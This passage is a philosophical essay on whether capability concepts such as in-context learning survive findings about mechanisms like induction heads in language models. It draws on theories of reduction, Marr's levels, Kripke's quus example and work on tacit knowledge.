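In the example, five tasks fall into two groups, which Francken labels working memory maintenance and working memory manipulation. Roughly, maintenance is like repeating a list of digits, and manipulation is like continually updating the items one has in mind. Evidence about the brain counts in the second step, but it doesn't override the rest.

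In *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Burnston goes further and denies that capacities such as memory explain behavior at all. On his view, the way the brain processes information in a particular task explains what people do, and words like "memory" help researchers notice differences between tasks that may affect that processing.

Researchers have also classified language models' abilities without looking inside them. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks to find groups of tasks on which the same models did well or badly. Three factors, which the paper calls reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling, explained much of the variation. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) divides capabilities into 14 domains and 91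 subskills by what a model does, and makes no claim about internal mechanisms.

Realists about capacities object that Francken's groupings are relative, since different purposes give different weights and so different groups. She replies that there may be no single correct list. Her position is coherent, but a researcher who can adjust the weights freely needs a way to identify bad groupings. The fourth step has to provide it, and Francken leaves its details to future research. For language models, researchers could make this step strict by forming the groups on some models, then checking in new models whether scores on some tasks in a group predict scores on the rest.

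### Applying the problems to induction heads

The textbook induction head matches identical tokens, but one head that Olsson and colleagues examined in a large model matched lines of the same category. Whether the two are the same kind of head depends on the description:

| Description | Heads it covers | Tasks it would group together |
|---|---|---|
| Finds an identical earlier token and copies what came next | Textbook induction heads | Repeating names and phrases |
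| Finds similar earlier text and uses what came next | Also heads that match by category or meaning | Also translation and invented labels, when examples show the pattern |
| Uses earlier text to predict the next token | Nearly all attention heads | Nearly everything a language model does |

The last description is as uninformative as calling the amygdala a director of resources. Choosing between the first two is harder. The first would suit a researcher explaining how a model finishes a surname it has already read, and the second would suit one explaining few-shot labeling. But a researcher can't use the head to decide whether those two behaviors belong to one capability, because classifying the head already requires a view on that question. The scores don't help much either, because one component can fit both descriptions. The category-matching head also scored highly on exact matching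 with random tokens.

It is just as unclear which components belong to a mechanism. The previous-token head seems to be part of the mechanism, since an ordinary induction head can't work without it. But when Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture of some models, induction heads formed without one. Someone who counts the previous-token head as a part therefore has to say that those models have a different mechanism.

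An experiment's design can also unintentionally determine which components count as part of a mechanism. Olsson and colleagues held attention patterns fixed during their ablations, so a previous-token head could look irrelevant to induction even though it might have looked essential if the patterns had been free to change.

In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing certain neurons from the model's feedforward layers damaged copying. Those neurons may do part of the copying, or they may prepare information that the model needs for any text. A control task would help to tell which, but only if it differs from copying in the right way.

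The choice of which heads to count as induction heads can change the conclusion. In the larger models Yin and Steinhardt studied, induction heads mattered more than random heads for few-shot accuracy only if the group included those that also ranked highly as function vector heads.

### Correcting concepts and measurements in turn

Francken and colleagues don't think this circularity is vicious, because a researcher who goes back to the tasks after studying the mechanisms can use different tasks and revised assumptions. In the dispute about expectations and vision, two studies had supported different mechanisms. Kok and colleagues then ran an experiment with a task that hadn't been part of the disagreement. Sounds told people which visual pattern to expect, and the results favored strengthening over suppression.

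Francken and colleagues compare this with the history of temperature, in which the philosopher Hasok Chang found a process he called *epistemic iteration*. Early thermometer makers also faced a circular problem. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know how much hotter it had become, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

The people who developed thermometers began with the feeling of hot and cold. Instruments that roughly followed this feeling turned out to be more consistent than the feeling itself, so people could use the instruments to correct it. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes.

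In the 1840s, the physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely, which made air the better standard. He did this before physicists had settled what heat was.

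Capabilities may be harder to correct in this way. Different instruments could converge on temperature because it turned out to be a single quantity, but "reasoning" may cover several things, and then no set of tests would converge on it. Francken and colleagues also acknowledge that the cycle might stop at an arrangement of tasks, capacities and mechanisms that is stable only because nobody has thought of a better one.

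### What exact intervention adds

Researchers can go through this cycle faster with a language model than with a brain, and they can measure what each choice leaves out. For example, Scherlis's test with idealized attention showed that describing an induction head as an exact matcher leaves out about a third of what it does in small models. Researchers could repeat his test on separate tasks. If exact matching recovered nearly all of the head's effect on repeated names but very little of its effect on translation, the difference between exact and similar matching would matter in deciding whether those two tasks share a capability.

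A version of Regnault's test is also possible, which is to check whether circuits found on different versions of the same task agree. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this with 32 versions of four tasks in three models. One task is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another is entity binding, which requires keeping track of which things go together. The study tested a circuit found on one version against another version for 136 pairs of versions.

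Circuits found on one version of a task often failed on another version. Some pairs of versions appeared to use different mechanisms, in all three models for indirect object identification and in one model for entity binding. The study found no such pairs for arithmetic or sequence completion. A task name can therefore cover several mechanisms, but rewording a task doesn't always change the mechanism.

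The same study shows why exact intervention can't replace deciding which tasks belong together. Given a deliberate mix of examples from two different tasks, existing methods could combine the tasks' distinct mechanisms into a single circuit. Someone who had wrongly grouped the two tasks would have found one circuit and might have taken it as confirmation of the grouping.

Interventions also measure the size of an effect but don't determine how large it must be for a component to belong in a circuit. Nearly every component changes the output a little on some prompt, so researchers have to set a cut-off, and a lower cut-off gives a larger circuit that overlaps with more of the others. Sometimes the circuit for one version of a task works on a second version, but the second version's circuit fails on the first. The study offers two explanations: the first mechanism includes the second, or they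 are distinct and share some parts. To choose between them, researchers have to decide whether the extra components in the first circuit belong to the same mechanism.

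## Theories of reduction and the fate of higher-level concepts

Once researchers agree on the mechanism behind a behavior, they still have to decide whether to keep the word they used for it. Scientists kept "temperature" after they found that the molecules of a hot gas move faster than those of a cold one. They dropped "phlogiston", a substance that burning things supposedly released, after Lavoisier explained combustion by the absorption of oxygen. Philosophers study such cases under the name *reduction*, the relation between a theory and a more basic theory that explains the same phenomena.

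### Nagel's bridge laws

Most of the debate goes back to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who set out his model of reduction most fully in 1961. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Nagel held that scientists reduce a theory by showing that its laws follow logically from those of a more basic one. When the two theories use different terms, as they often do, the derivation needs *bridge laws* to connect those terms.

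Temperature is the standard example. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its temperature T:

PV = μRT

where μ is the amount of gas in moles and R is a constant. Newton's mechanics has no term for temperature. But if a gas consists of n molecules that bounce around a container according to Newton's laws, their collisions with the walls produce a pressure that satisfies

PV = (2n/3) · E

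where E is the average kinetic energy of a molecule (half its mass times the square of its speed). The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, point out that the two laws have the same form. They agree exactly if

E = (3/2) · (μR/n) · T

This is the bridge law, and substituting it into the second equation gives the first. The quantity μR/n is the same for every gas, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so at 300 kelvin (a warm room) the average energy is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The derivation also explains why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside it. The molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often.

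Nagel allowed that a bridge law could follow from the meanings of words, be a convention, or state a fact about the world. The bridge law for temperature states a fact that physicists had to discover. He also required bridge laws to be well established, which stops a scientist from inventing one just to make a derivation work.

Some philosophers dispute even the standard example, the reduction of gas temperature to average kinetic energy. Needham argues that a proper statement of the basic theory has to include every condition the derivation needs, and that the reduction then fails.

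### A candidate bridge law for in-context learning

The work on induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, suggests a simple bridge law:

*A model learns in context if and only if it has working induction heads.*

If this were true, researchers could derive a generalization about behavior from how attention heads work. For example, a longer text gives induction heads more to copy from, so a model that has them should predict late tokens better than early ones, as models do.

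Few-shot tasks cast doubt on the "if" half of the law. The small GPT-3 models that Pan and colleagues tested did badly with meaningless labels, although they very probably have induction heads, like the multi-layer models that Olsson and colleagues examined.

The "only if" half fails more clearly. Gibson and colleagues describe networks that learned in context by looking up stored chains, without an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy in larger language models depends mainly on function vector heads.

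Olsson and colleagues' ablations fit a narrower law much better, one that connects induction heads with the fall in prediction error in small transformers without neurons. But unlike the law for temperature, this law does not let us calculate one quantity from another. A comparable law would give a model's gain from context as a function of the strength of its induction heads. The nearest evidence for one is the inconclusive correlation in *Reading Without a Reader*.

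On Nagel's account of reduction, researchers have not reduced in-context learning to induction heads. His account is little help in deciding what to do next, because a failed derivation might mean that the concept is bad, the bridge law is wrong or the basic theory is incomplete.

### Deriving a corrected theory

Nagel's model also seems to have trouble with old theories that are slightly false, since a true theory can't logically entail a false one. Kenneth Schaffner answered that scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory. Clifford Hooker gave the idea this form in 1981:

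basic theory + limiting conditions → corrected version of the old theory

corrected version ≈ old theory

If physicists falsely assume that everything moves much more slowly than light, they can derive from Einstein's special relativity laws that no experiment could tell apart from Newton's. For a planet moving at 30 kilometers per second, the two theories' values for momentum differ by about five parts in a billion. Yet the theories describe the world differently. Newton treated a body's mass and length as properties it has on its own, whereas in relativity they depend on the frame of reference.

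The Churchlands arrange historical cases by how much of the old theory its successor preserves. Temperature is near the end where most is preserved, because physicists could identify it with something in the new theory. Newton's mass is nearer the middle, since it survives only in modified form. Phlogiston and caloric, a fluid that was supposed to make things hot, are at the other end. Nothing in the newer theories corresponded to either, so scientists stopped believing in them.

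Defenders of Nagel reply that this adds less than it seems to. Nagel himself wrote that a good reducing theory should correct the old laws, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that critics misrepresented him on this point. Ronald Endicott also objected that replacing a theory isn't reducing it, so the replacement end of the range doesn't belong in an account of reduction, while the other end repeats Nagel's model.

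Hooker's range is still useful for in-context learning. Researchers can derive from induction heads that small transformers use repetition to predict better as a text goes on. This matches part of what people meant by "in-context learning" but leaves out translation from examples and tasks with arbitrary labels. The concept therefore seems to belong in the middle of the range, so researchers should revise it rather than keep it unchanged or drop it. But Hooker's scheme doesn't specify how close a match has to be, so someone who gives more weight to the missing cases could argue for dropping the concept on the same evidence.

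A mismatch between levels may be a poor reason to drop a higher-level concept. McCauley, in *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology*, separates theories that succeed each other at one level from theories that describe different levels. The phlogiston and oxygen theories were rival chemical accounts of burning, so chemists had to choose between them. A theory of behavior and a theory of the parts that produce it need not compete. On this view, a better description of behavior could displace the concept of in-context learning. One candidate is Pan and colleagues' division of it into task recognition and task learning, which they drew by changing prompts, without looking inside the models.

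A failed reduction doesn't always count against the higher-level theory. In the late nineteenth century, physicists expected to explain Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism by the mechanics of an invisible medium, the aether. Einstein's relativity did away with the aether, and Maxwell's theory turned out to be fundamental.

### Fodor's defense of the special sciences

Fodor (1974) argued in *Special Sciences* that scientists should expect most bridge laws to fail and shouldn't worry about it. His example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that when two coins have the same face value, people spend the one with less valuable metal and keep the other.

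People have paid for things with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing checks. A physical description that covered every payment would have to be a long list:

x is a monetary exchange if and only if x is P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

where each P is a different physical description. The list might be accurate, but the items on it have nothing interesting in common except that they are payments, so Fodor denies that the statement is a law of nature. He still accepts that every payment is a physical event, a view he calls *token physicalism*. He rejects only the stronger claim that each category of economics or psychology corresponds to a category of physics.

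This variety of physical forms also explains why higher-level laws have exceptions. Most of the physical events that count as monetary exchanges might lead to the result an economist predicts, while a few don't. The basic physical laws hold in every case and explain why the unusual ones turned out differently. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but they would also lose the generalizations they wanted to state.

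A bridge statement for in-context learning could take the same form: a model learns in context if and only if it has induction heads, or function vector heads, or a circuit that looks up familiar chains, and so on. On Fodor's view, researchers could accept this list and keep the concept, as long as some useful generalizations held for everything on it. Gibson's networks that couldn't predict new chains would be an exception to the generalization that models adapt to what they read, and their circuits would explain why.

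### Kim's jade example

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that different structures could produce the same mental state but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. His argument begins with jade, which mineralogists found to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. "Jade is green" looks like a law with millions of confirming samples. But suppose every sample examined turned out to be jadeite. People would then have good evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite.

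Grouping unlike things in one category makes claims about them too easy to confirm. If evidence about some members of a category always supported claims about the rest, a thousand green emeralds would confirm that everything that is either an emerald or a fire engine is green, and therefore that fire engines are green. Kim considers the objection that any category can be split this way, for instance into African and non-African emeralds. He replies that these two groups are alike in the relevant respects, so evidence about one does support conclusions about the other.

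He then applies this to pain. Suppose that one brain state produces pain in humans and a very different one in Martians. According to his *causal inheritance principle*, each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. Evidence that pain makes humans anxious therefore gives little reason to expect the same of Martians. In place of one science of pain, Kim expects a separate theory for each kind of creature, reduced by bridge laws that apply only to that kind:

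if x has structure S, then x has mental state M if and only if x has physical state P

He calls these *local reductions*. For language models, one local law is the narrower law for small transformers, and another could connect function vector heads with few-shot accuracy in larger models. Each fits the evidence better than the single law, though function vector heads do not account for everything a model can do with examples.

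Gibson's networks resemble jade, a term that covers two different minerals. Good results on familiar chains carry over to new ones only in networks that don't rely on stored chains. Because the failures correspond to differences in mechanism, there is more reason to divide the networks into two kinds than to treat one group as exceptions.

But different structures can also obey a common law, as the Churchlands' example of temperature shows. Temperature is average kinetic energy only in a gas. In a solid, the vibrating particles' energy keeps switching between kinetic and potential, and in a plasma several kinds of energy contribute. Even a vacuum has a temperature, which depends on the wavelengths of the radiation passing through it. All of these obey the same laws of equilibrium, so a physicist who has studied heat flow between gases can predict much about solids. The Churchlands offered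 this example against the claim that psychology can't be reduced, but it also weakens Kim's suggestion that a category with physically different realizations can't support laws. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, likewise denies that multiple realization disqualifies psychological categories.

Whether a concept resembles jade or temperature is therefore partly an empirical question. Researchers can test whether a generalization established in models with one mechanism also holds in models with another. Some generalizations, such as the fall in prediction error over a text, hold in both small and large models, while others, such as the ability to learn arbitrary labels, do not.

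### Intervening on parts without deriving laws

John Bickle extended Hooker's account and later argued that neuroscientists could do without derivations between theories. In his view, they reduce a mental capacity directly when they change something in a cell or molecule and observe the effect on behavior. His main example is memory consolidation, the process that turns a recent memory into a lasting one. In some animals, interfering with a particular protein in nerve cells blocks long-term memory but spares short-term memory. Bickle thinks that once neuroscientists can explain memory this way, psychological explanations are useful only as guides for further research.

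Ablation in language models is much like the method Bickle describes. He would not need a bridge law to count Crosbie and Shutova's experiment as a reduction, in which removing a few induction heads sharply lowered Llama's accuracy on the repetition task. But the result explains in-context learning only if the repetition task is a good test of it, and no intervention on heads can establish that.

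A higher-level capacity can also keep its explanatory role after a successful reduction. In *The Material Mind*, Kistler discusses the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which neuroscientists have found the cellular basis of some simple forms of learning. He argues that an ability can depend on its parts, yet be distinct from them and cause behavior.

The philosophers Carl Craver and William Bechtel hold that a researcher explains what a system does by describing its mechanism, which is how its parts work together to do it. Craver denies that this is a kind of reduction, while Bechtel considers it a modest form of reduction. Neither requires laws at one level to follow from laws at another. Evidence about the parts limits what can be true of the whole, and vice versa.

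Work on induction heads shows both kinds of limit. The limits of a single attention head rule out some explanations of how an ordinary one-layer model might continue a new pattern. Conversely, models can repeat a surname they never saw in training, which rules out a mechanism that only looks up stored names.

A mechanist would say that the proposed bridge law ties in-context learning too closely to one component. Induction heads can contribute to in-context learning without being present in every case of it, just as a spring is part of many clocks but not all. The researcher would describe what the heads contribute to each behavior and change the concept if the behaviors turned out to have little in common. This approach fits the evidence better than an "if and only if" law, but the researcher must still decide where one mechanism ends and another begins, a problem that Francken, Slors and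 Craver described.

The accounts lead to different conditions for keeping, revising or dropping a concept. Their defenders do not always state these conditions, so some entries extend their views:

| Account | Keep the concept | Revise or split it | Drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel | Well-established bridge laws connect it to the basic theory | The basic theory corrects the old laws | No clear condition |
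| Schaffner, Hooker and the Churchlands | The derived theory closely matches the old one | The match is partial | There is hardly any match |
| Fodor | It supports generalizations of its own | The generalizations hold only for some cases | The generalizations fail |
| Kim | One kind of structure underlies all cases | Different structures underlie different cases | Nothing physical underlies it, as with alchemy |
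| Bickle | It still guides research | Interventions separate its cases | A cellular explanation makes it unnecessary, even as a guide |
| Craver and Bechtel | Organized parts produce what it describes | The parts show that it combines several activities | No parts do anything like it |

### Resistance to eliminating everyday concepts

Most people are less willing to give up the concepts of belief and memory than that of caloric. In the 1980s, the Churchlands argued that everyday explanations of what people do, in terms of beliefs and desires, rely on a theory of the mind that neuroscience might show to be false. Philosophers call this theory *folk psychology*, and the view that science will discard it *eliminative materialism*. The Churchlands did not think that a failure to reduce folk psychology to neuroscience would protect it, since the reduction might fail because the theory is badly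 wrong.

Fodor defended folk psychology because he thought people had no conceivable alternative to it. Dewhurst, in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, argues that both sides of the debate over folk psychology wrongly assumed that everyday talk about the mind describes mechanisms inside the head. He thinks people use such talk to interpret and predict the behavior of whole persons. "She thinks the shop is open" helps explain why someone is walking there without committing the speaker to any claim about her neurons. On this view, neuroscientists could stop using "belief" to classify brain activity while everyone kept using the word in everyday life.

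Kim reaches a related position by distinguishing concepts from the kinds of thing they refer to. People can identify jade by its color and hardness, even though the word covers more than one mineral. "Pain" could likewise remain a useful word even if pains had no common physical basis. The Churchlands, despite their reputation as eliminativists, also expected psychology to survive a successful reduction, as chemistry survived quantum physics.

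Dewhurst's defense works better for descriptions of what a model does than for explanations of why it does it. A user who says that a chatbot "remembered" her name is describing what it did, and a finding about attention heads can't show that she was wrong. An engineer might say that a model will handle arbitrary labels because it has the same ability that lets it translate from examples. If different mechanisms produce the two behaviors, that explanation is false, even if the model gets the labels right.

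## Whether a mechanism can refute a capability defined by its task

The engineer's explanation failed because she assumed that one internal ability produced two behaviors. She could avoid that mistake by using capability words to claim less. "This device can add" might mean only that the device takes in two numbers and returns their sum. In that case, nothing anyone finds inside it could show that it can't add, as long as the sums come out right. Philosophers who use capability words this way often start from the work of the neuroscientist David Marr.

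### Marr's three levels

Marr studied vision and came to doubt that recordings from single nerve cells could explain it. Physiologists had found cells that respond to hands, but nobody could use that finding to program a computer to detect a hand. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*, Marr argued that people need to understand an information-processing system at three levels, which he explained using the example of a supermarket cash register.

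The *computational level* covers what the register does and why. It adds, and Marr traced this to the way people expect shopping to work:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something.
- The order in which goods reach the cashier doesn't affect the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately doesn't affect the total.
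- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

A register that multiplied prices would break the first rule, because an item priced at zero would make the whole bill zero. The four rules nearly define addition, though Marr thought they defined it completely. An operation such as the cube root of x³ + y³ also satisfies all four, and a register using it would charge about $4.50 for items priced at $3 and $4. A further rule, that two of the same item cost twice as much as one, excludes this operation.

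The *algorithmic level* covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows. To add 5 to 37, a person using decimal digits adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1 to get 42. In binary, 37 is 100101 and 5 is 101, and adding them takes different steps but gives 101010, which is also 42. The *implementation level* covers the physical parts. A child and a register may follow the same algorithm, though the child uses a brain and the register uses transistors.

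Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely", and his own research on depth perception is an example. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human vision showed that the brain doesn't use the first and suggested that it uses something like the second, but their computational theory stayed the same.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. It begins its computational-level analysis with the training objective, next-token prediction, and places circuits such as induction heads at the implementation level.

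### The immunity argument

Marr's scheme suggests an argument that capabilities are immune to findings about mechanisms:

1. To credit a system with a capability is to state what function it computes.
2. Many mechanisms can compute the same function.
3. Whichever of those mechanisms researchers find, the statement about the function remains true.
4. So no finding about a mechanism can refute the claim that the system has the capability.

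The transformer that learned clock arithmetic seems to fit the argument that a capability is defined by its task. Someone who accepts that argument would say that the transformer can do clock arithmetic just as a child can, whatever method the transformer uses.

The philosopher Frances Egan supports part of this in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017). She defends explanations in which a theorist proposes that a system computes a certain mathematical function, then shows how computing it in the system's normal environment amounts to exercising the capability.

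One of Egan's examples is Marr's theory of how vision finds edges. A simplified version takes each point in a row of brightness values, adds its two neighbors and subtracts twice the value at the point itself. For the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, the four inner points give 0, 40, −40, 0, and the sign changes where the brightness jumps. Because jumps in brightness often mark the edges of objects, a system that computes this function can find edges. Egan holds that this account can explain the capability even if nobody knows how neurons do the calculation.

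The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi argues that the computational level is the right one for studying cognition, and that cognitive scientists should classify capacities partly by their relations to the outside world, whereas neuroscientists often classify by internal structure. Doctors similarly define sunburn partly by its cause, although a lamp could damage skin in the same way. On this view, finding that one capacity uses two circuits is no reason to split it into two capacities.

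Neither philosopher's view depends on the fourth step. Egan claims that a theorist can explain a capability without knowing the mechanism, which is compatible with a later discovery that the system never computed the proposed function. Khalidi expects the sciences of mind and brain to constrain each other. The third step also applies only to mechanisms that compute the function, and a researcher may not know whether a given system's mechanism does.

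### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein contains an example that shows why correct answers don't settle this. He invented a function called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Problem | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 30 | 42 | 42 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

A device could correctly add all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, and its answers would fit both addition and quus. A correct answer to 68 plus 57 would rule out quus, but not a similar function that departs from addition only above 1,000. However many sums the device has done, some function other than addition agrees with all of them.

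Suppose two devices have both passed the 3,249 tests. An engineer opens the first and finds a circuit that adds column by column and carries. In the second, she finds a table of 3,249 stored answers and an instruction to return 5 for anything else. She now has good reason to say that the second device computes quus, and she withdraws the claim that it can add, although she has not seen it make a mistake. She has used a finding at Marr's lower levels to refute a description at the top level.

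A defender of immunity can correctly reply that one more test would have exposed the second device, and testing often takes less work than taking a system apart. But the tester needs to know which sums to try, and the table shows at once that anything above 56 will do. Similarly, the circuits in Gibson and colleagues' small networks explained why some of those networks failed on new chains.

Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus", and he did not think that looking inside a machine would answer this. He argued that a machine raises the same difficulty, because it is finite and can break down. If an eight-digit cash register adds 1 to 99,999,999 and displays 00,000,000, it may be adding with too small a display, or it may be correctly computing a different function that starts again from zero. The wiring is the same either way. People call the result an overflow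 error because they know that shoppers want a total, and that purpose is the "why" in Marr's computational level.

A system's mechanism and the purpose people have for it each determine part of what it computes. The immunity argument depends on the function being settled before anyone looks inside the system. That is reasonable for a cash register, whose designers chose its function, but nobody chose the function that a language model computes when it answers an arithmetic question.

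### One cause behind a pattern of performance

The philosophers Martin Davies and Christopher Peacocke proposed a standard that requires more than correct answers but doesn't require a particular algorithm. On their view, a system has a competence if a single causal state explains a whole pattern of its performance. Peacocke placed claims about competence at "level 1.5", between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, because they identify the information a system draws on without specifying the steps it follows.

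Davies took up Gareth Evans's example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore 100 possible sentences, such as "Ann sings". One speaker has memorized what each sentence means. Another has learned the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Both understand every sentence, but if the second speaker forgets "Ann", they stop understanding all ten sentences about Ann, whereas the first could forget one sentence and still understand the other 99. A single state underlies the second speaker's understanding of those ten sentences, so it is right to credit that speaker with knowing the name.

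Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses Davies's account to ask whether a language model can know a fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Davies called this kind of state *tacit knowledge*, and set three conditions for attributing it to a network:

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must represent something. Sentences do.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that belong together in meaning must go through a common causal factor. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" should both depend on the same internal structure.
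- **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs must share some physical property that sends them to that structure.

Davies thought that neural networks that spread each concept over many units fail the third condition. Such a network may represent "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no identical property. Budding relaxes the condition. A transformer represents words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this similarity is enough to direct them to the same processing.

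For causal systematicity, she relies on experiments by Meng and colleagues from 2022. They corrupted a model's activations until it no longer completed a sentence about a fact correctly, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. Those activations were in feedforward layers in the middle of the network. Meng and colleagues then edited the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The edited models also gave the new city for rephrased questions, and the edits mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. After an edit changed the tower's location to Berlin, a model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

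A model that had memorized each sentence separately should have changed its answer only to the edited sentence. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, because the edits sometimes failed to carry over to a rephrased question or altered an unrelated fact. She also reports that Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments and found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well. Their finding weakens the case, because if edits in several places can alter a whole pattern of answers, the experiment doesn't show where the original model stored the fact, or that it stored it in one place. It can still show that one edit is enough to alter the pattern.

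Under Davies's standard, a mechanism can still clearly count against a capability. If a model's right answers about the Eiffel Tower came from unrelated memorized sentences, the model would not have tacit knowledge of the tower's location, even with a perfect score. The common factor can differ between models, and could be a group of attention heads in one and a feedforward layer in another. But the standard applies only to a pattern that someone has already specified. Function vector heads could meet it as the common factor behind few-shot antonym and capital-city tasks, but not meet it for in-context learning as a whole.

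### Whether the levels are independent

David Kaplan and Carl Craver deny that a computational-level account alone can explain a capability. They argue that a model of a cognitive capacity explains it only to the extent that the model's parts correspond to parts of the mechanism. Otherwise the model just describes what needs explaining. If they are right, "it can add" may remain true whatever we discover about a device's wiring, but only because it never explained why the device gives the answers it does. That would make the capability an intervening variable, in MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms.

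Egan denies this, and the cash register example partly supports her. The fact that the register adds explains why the order of the goods makes no difference to the bill, and describing the wiring would add little to that explanation. But that fact doesn't explain why the bill goes wrong at 100 million. Marr also thought that different facts need explanations at different levels. He attributed afterimages, such as the one people see after staring at a light bulb, mainly to the physical mechanisms of vision. Explaining why a drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations also requires mentioning the two three-dimensional shapes it could depict.

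William Bechtel and Oron Shagrir raise a different objection to the separation. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* (2015), they argue that Marr also meant the computational level to explain why a system needs to compute its function, which requires studying the environment and the tasks it sets. Many philosophers have instead read that level as a statement of the phenomenon, with the explanation left to the levels below. Bechtel and Shagrir also argue that researchers can't say exactly what a mechanism does without considering its environment and tasks. On this reading, researchers need the computational level to know what to explain about a mechanism.

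An example that Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, discusses makes the dependence on surroundings vivid. A simplified version has a component with two inputs, each of which can be at low, medium or high voltage. It gives a low output if both inputs are low, a high output if both are high, and a medium output otherwise. What it computes depends on which voltages count as 1:

| Inputs | Output | If medium and high count as 1 | If only high counts as 1 |
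|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, medium | Medium | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, high | Medium | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Medium, high | Medium | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column is the logical function OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. The fourth is AND, which gives 1 only if both are. If the component drives a motor that starts at medium voltage, OR explains when the motor runs. If the motor needs high voltage, AND explains it. An engineer could know everything about the component and still not know which function explains when the motor runs.

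This is a problem for inferring a capability from a circuit, and it gives Khalidi a reason to classify capacities by how they relate to things outside the system. The immunity argument still fails, because the component's wiring rules out most functions. For example, no choice of which voltages count as 1 would make it output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

### Next-word prediction as the real task

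Even someone who accepts that tasks define capabilities must still say which task a language model performs. A user who asks a model to decode a message would say that it is decoding. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, start instead from the problem developers trained the model to solve, predicting the next word of Internet text. They tie this approach to Marr's computational level and expect the original problem to leave traces in everything else a model does. They compare this to human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to our walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs.

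They derived a prediction from Bayes' rule. Given an input, a model should favor the output that maximizes

P(input | output) · P(output)

where the second term is how common the output is as a piece of text. In a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, only one message fits the coded text. The first term is therefore zero for all the others, and the second shouldn't matter. But a network's estimates are imperfect. GPT-4, given a coded sentence that said people's names "were chanted for security reasons", answered that they "were changed". Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives the coded text a probability of 0.9 under "chanted" and 0.05 under "changed", but finds "changed" 100 times as likely in a sentence like this. The products stand at 0.9 to 5, so the common word wins.

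GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It also scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places, which are the most common in Internet text, and under 3% on every other shift. A person who can decode a shift of 13 by counting back through the alphabet can also decode a shift of 12.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, and they warn against reading their results as proof that models can't do the hard ones. Their evidence still shows that "GPT-4 can decode shift ciphers" was too broad a description. A better one would specify the common shifts and mention the bias toward likely sentences. Testing alone could have shown this, but considering the training objective helped the researchers decide what to test.

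Other authors object to treating next-word prediction as a full account of what a model does. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for attempts to settle disputes about a model's capacities by saying that it predicts tokens or multiplies matrices. They hold that these disputes concern causal mechanisms, so they also disagree with the immunity argument. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, likewise reject the inference from a simple objective to a simple capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy even though evolution optimized his brain for reproduction.

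As the objection correctly states, an objective doesn't determine the method a system uses to meet it. Decoding and predicting can also be compatible, since the best way to predict the text after a coded message and the words "this means" is to decode the message. But next-word prediction explains the model's mistakes better than decoding does.

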